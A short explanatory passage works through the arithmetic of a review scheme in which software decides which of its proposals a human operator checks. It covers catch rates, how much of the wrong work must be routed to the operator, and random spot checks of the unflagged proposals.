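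This catches as many errors as before only if the software sends the operator enough of the wrong proposals. In the original example, two of the 200 proposals were wrong and the operator missed 0.6 per shift on average. If the operator now catches 90% of the wrong proposals they receive, the software would have to send them at least 78% of all the wrong ones so that no more get through than before. The best program in Marot's competition announced five in eight failures in time. If the software sent only that share of the wrong proposals to the operator, about 0.9 per shift would get through.

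The limits therefore have to be tight enough that an error among the other 180 does little harm. The company could also send the operator ten of those 180 at random. Reviewing them would take another hour, at six minutes each, but it would show the operator what ordinary proposals look like and help the company estimate how many wrong ones the sorting misses.
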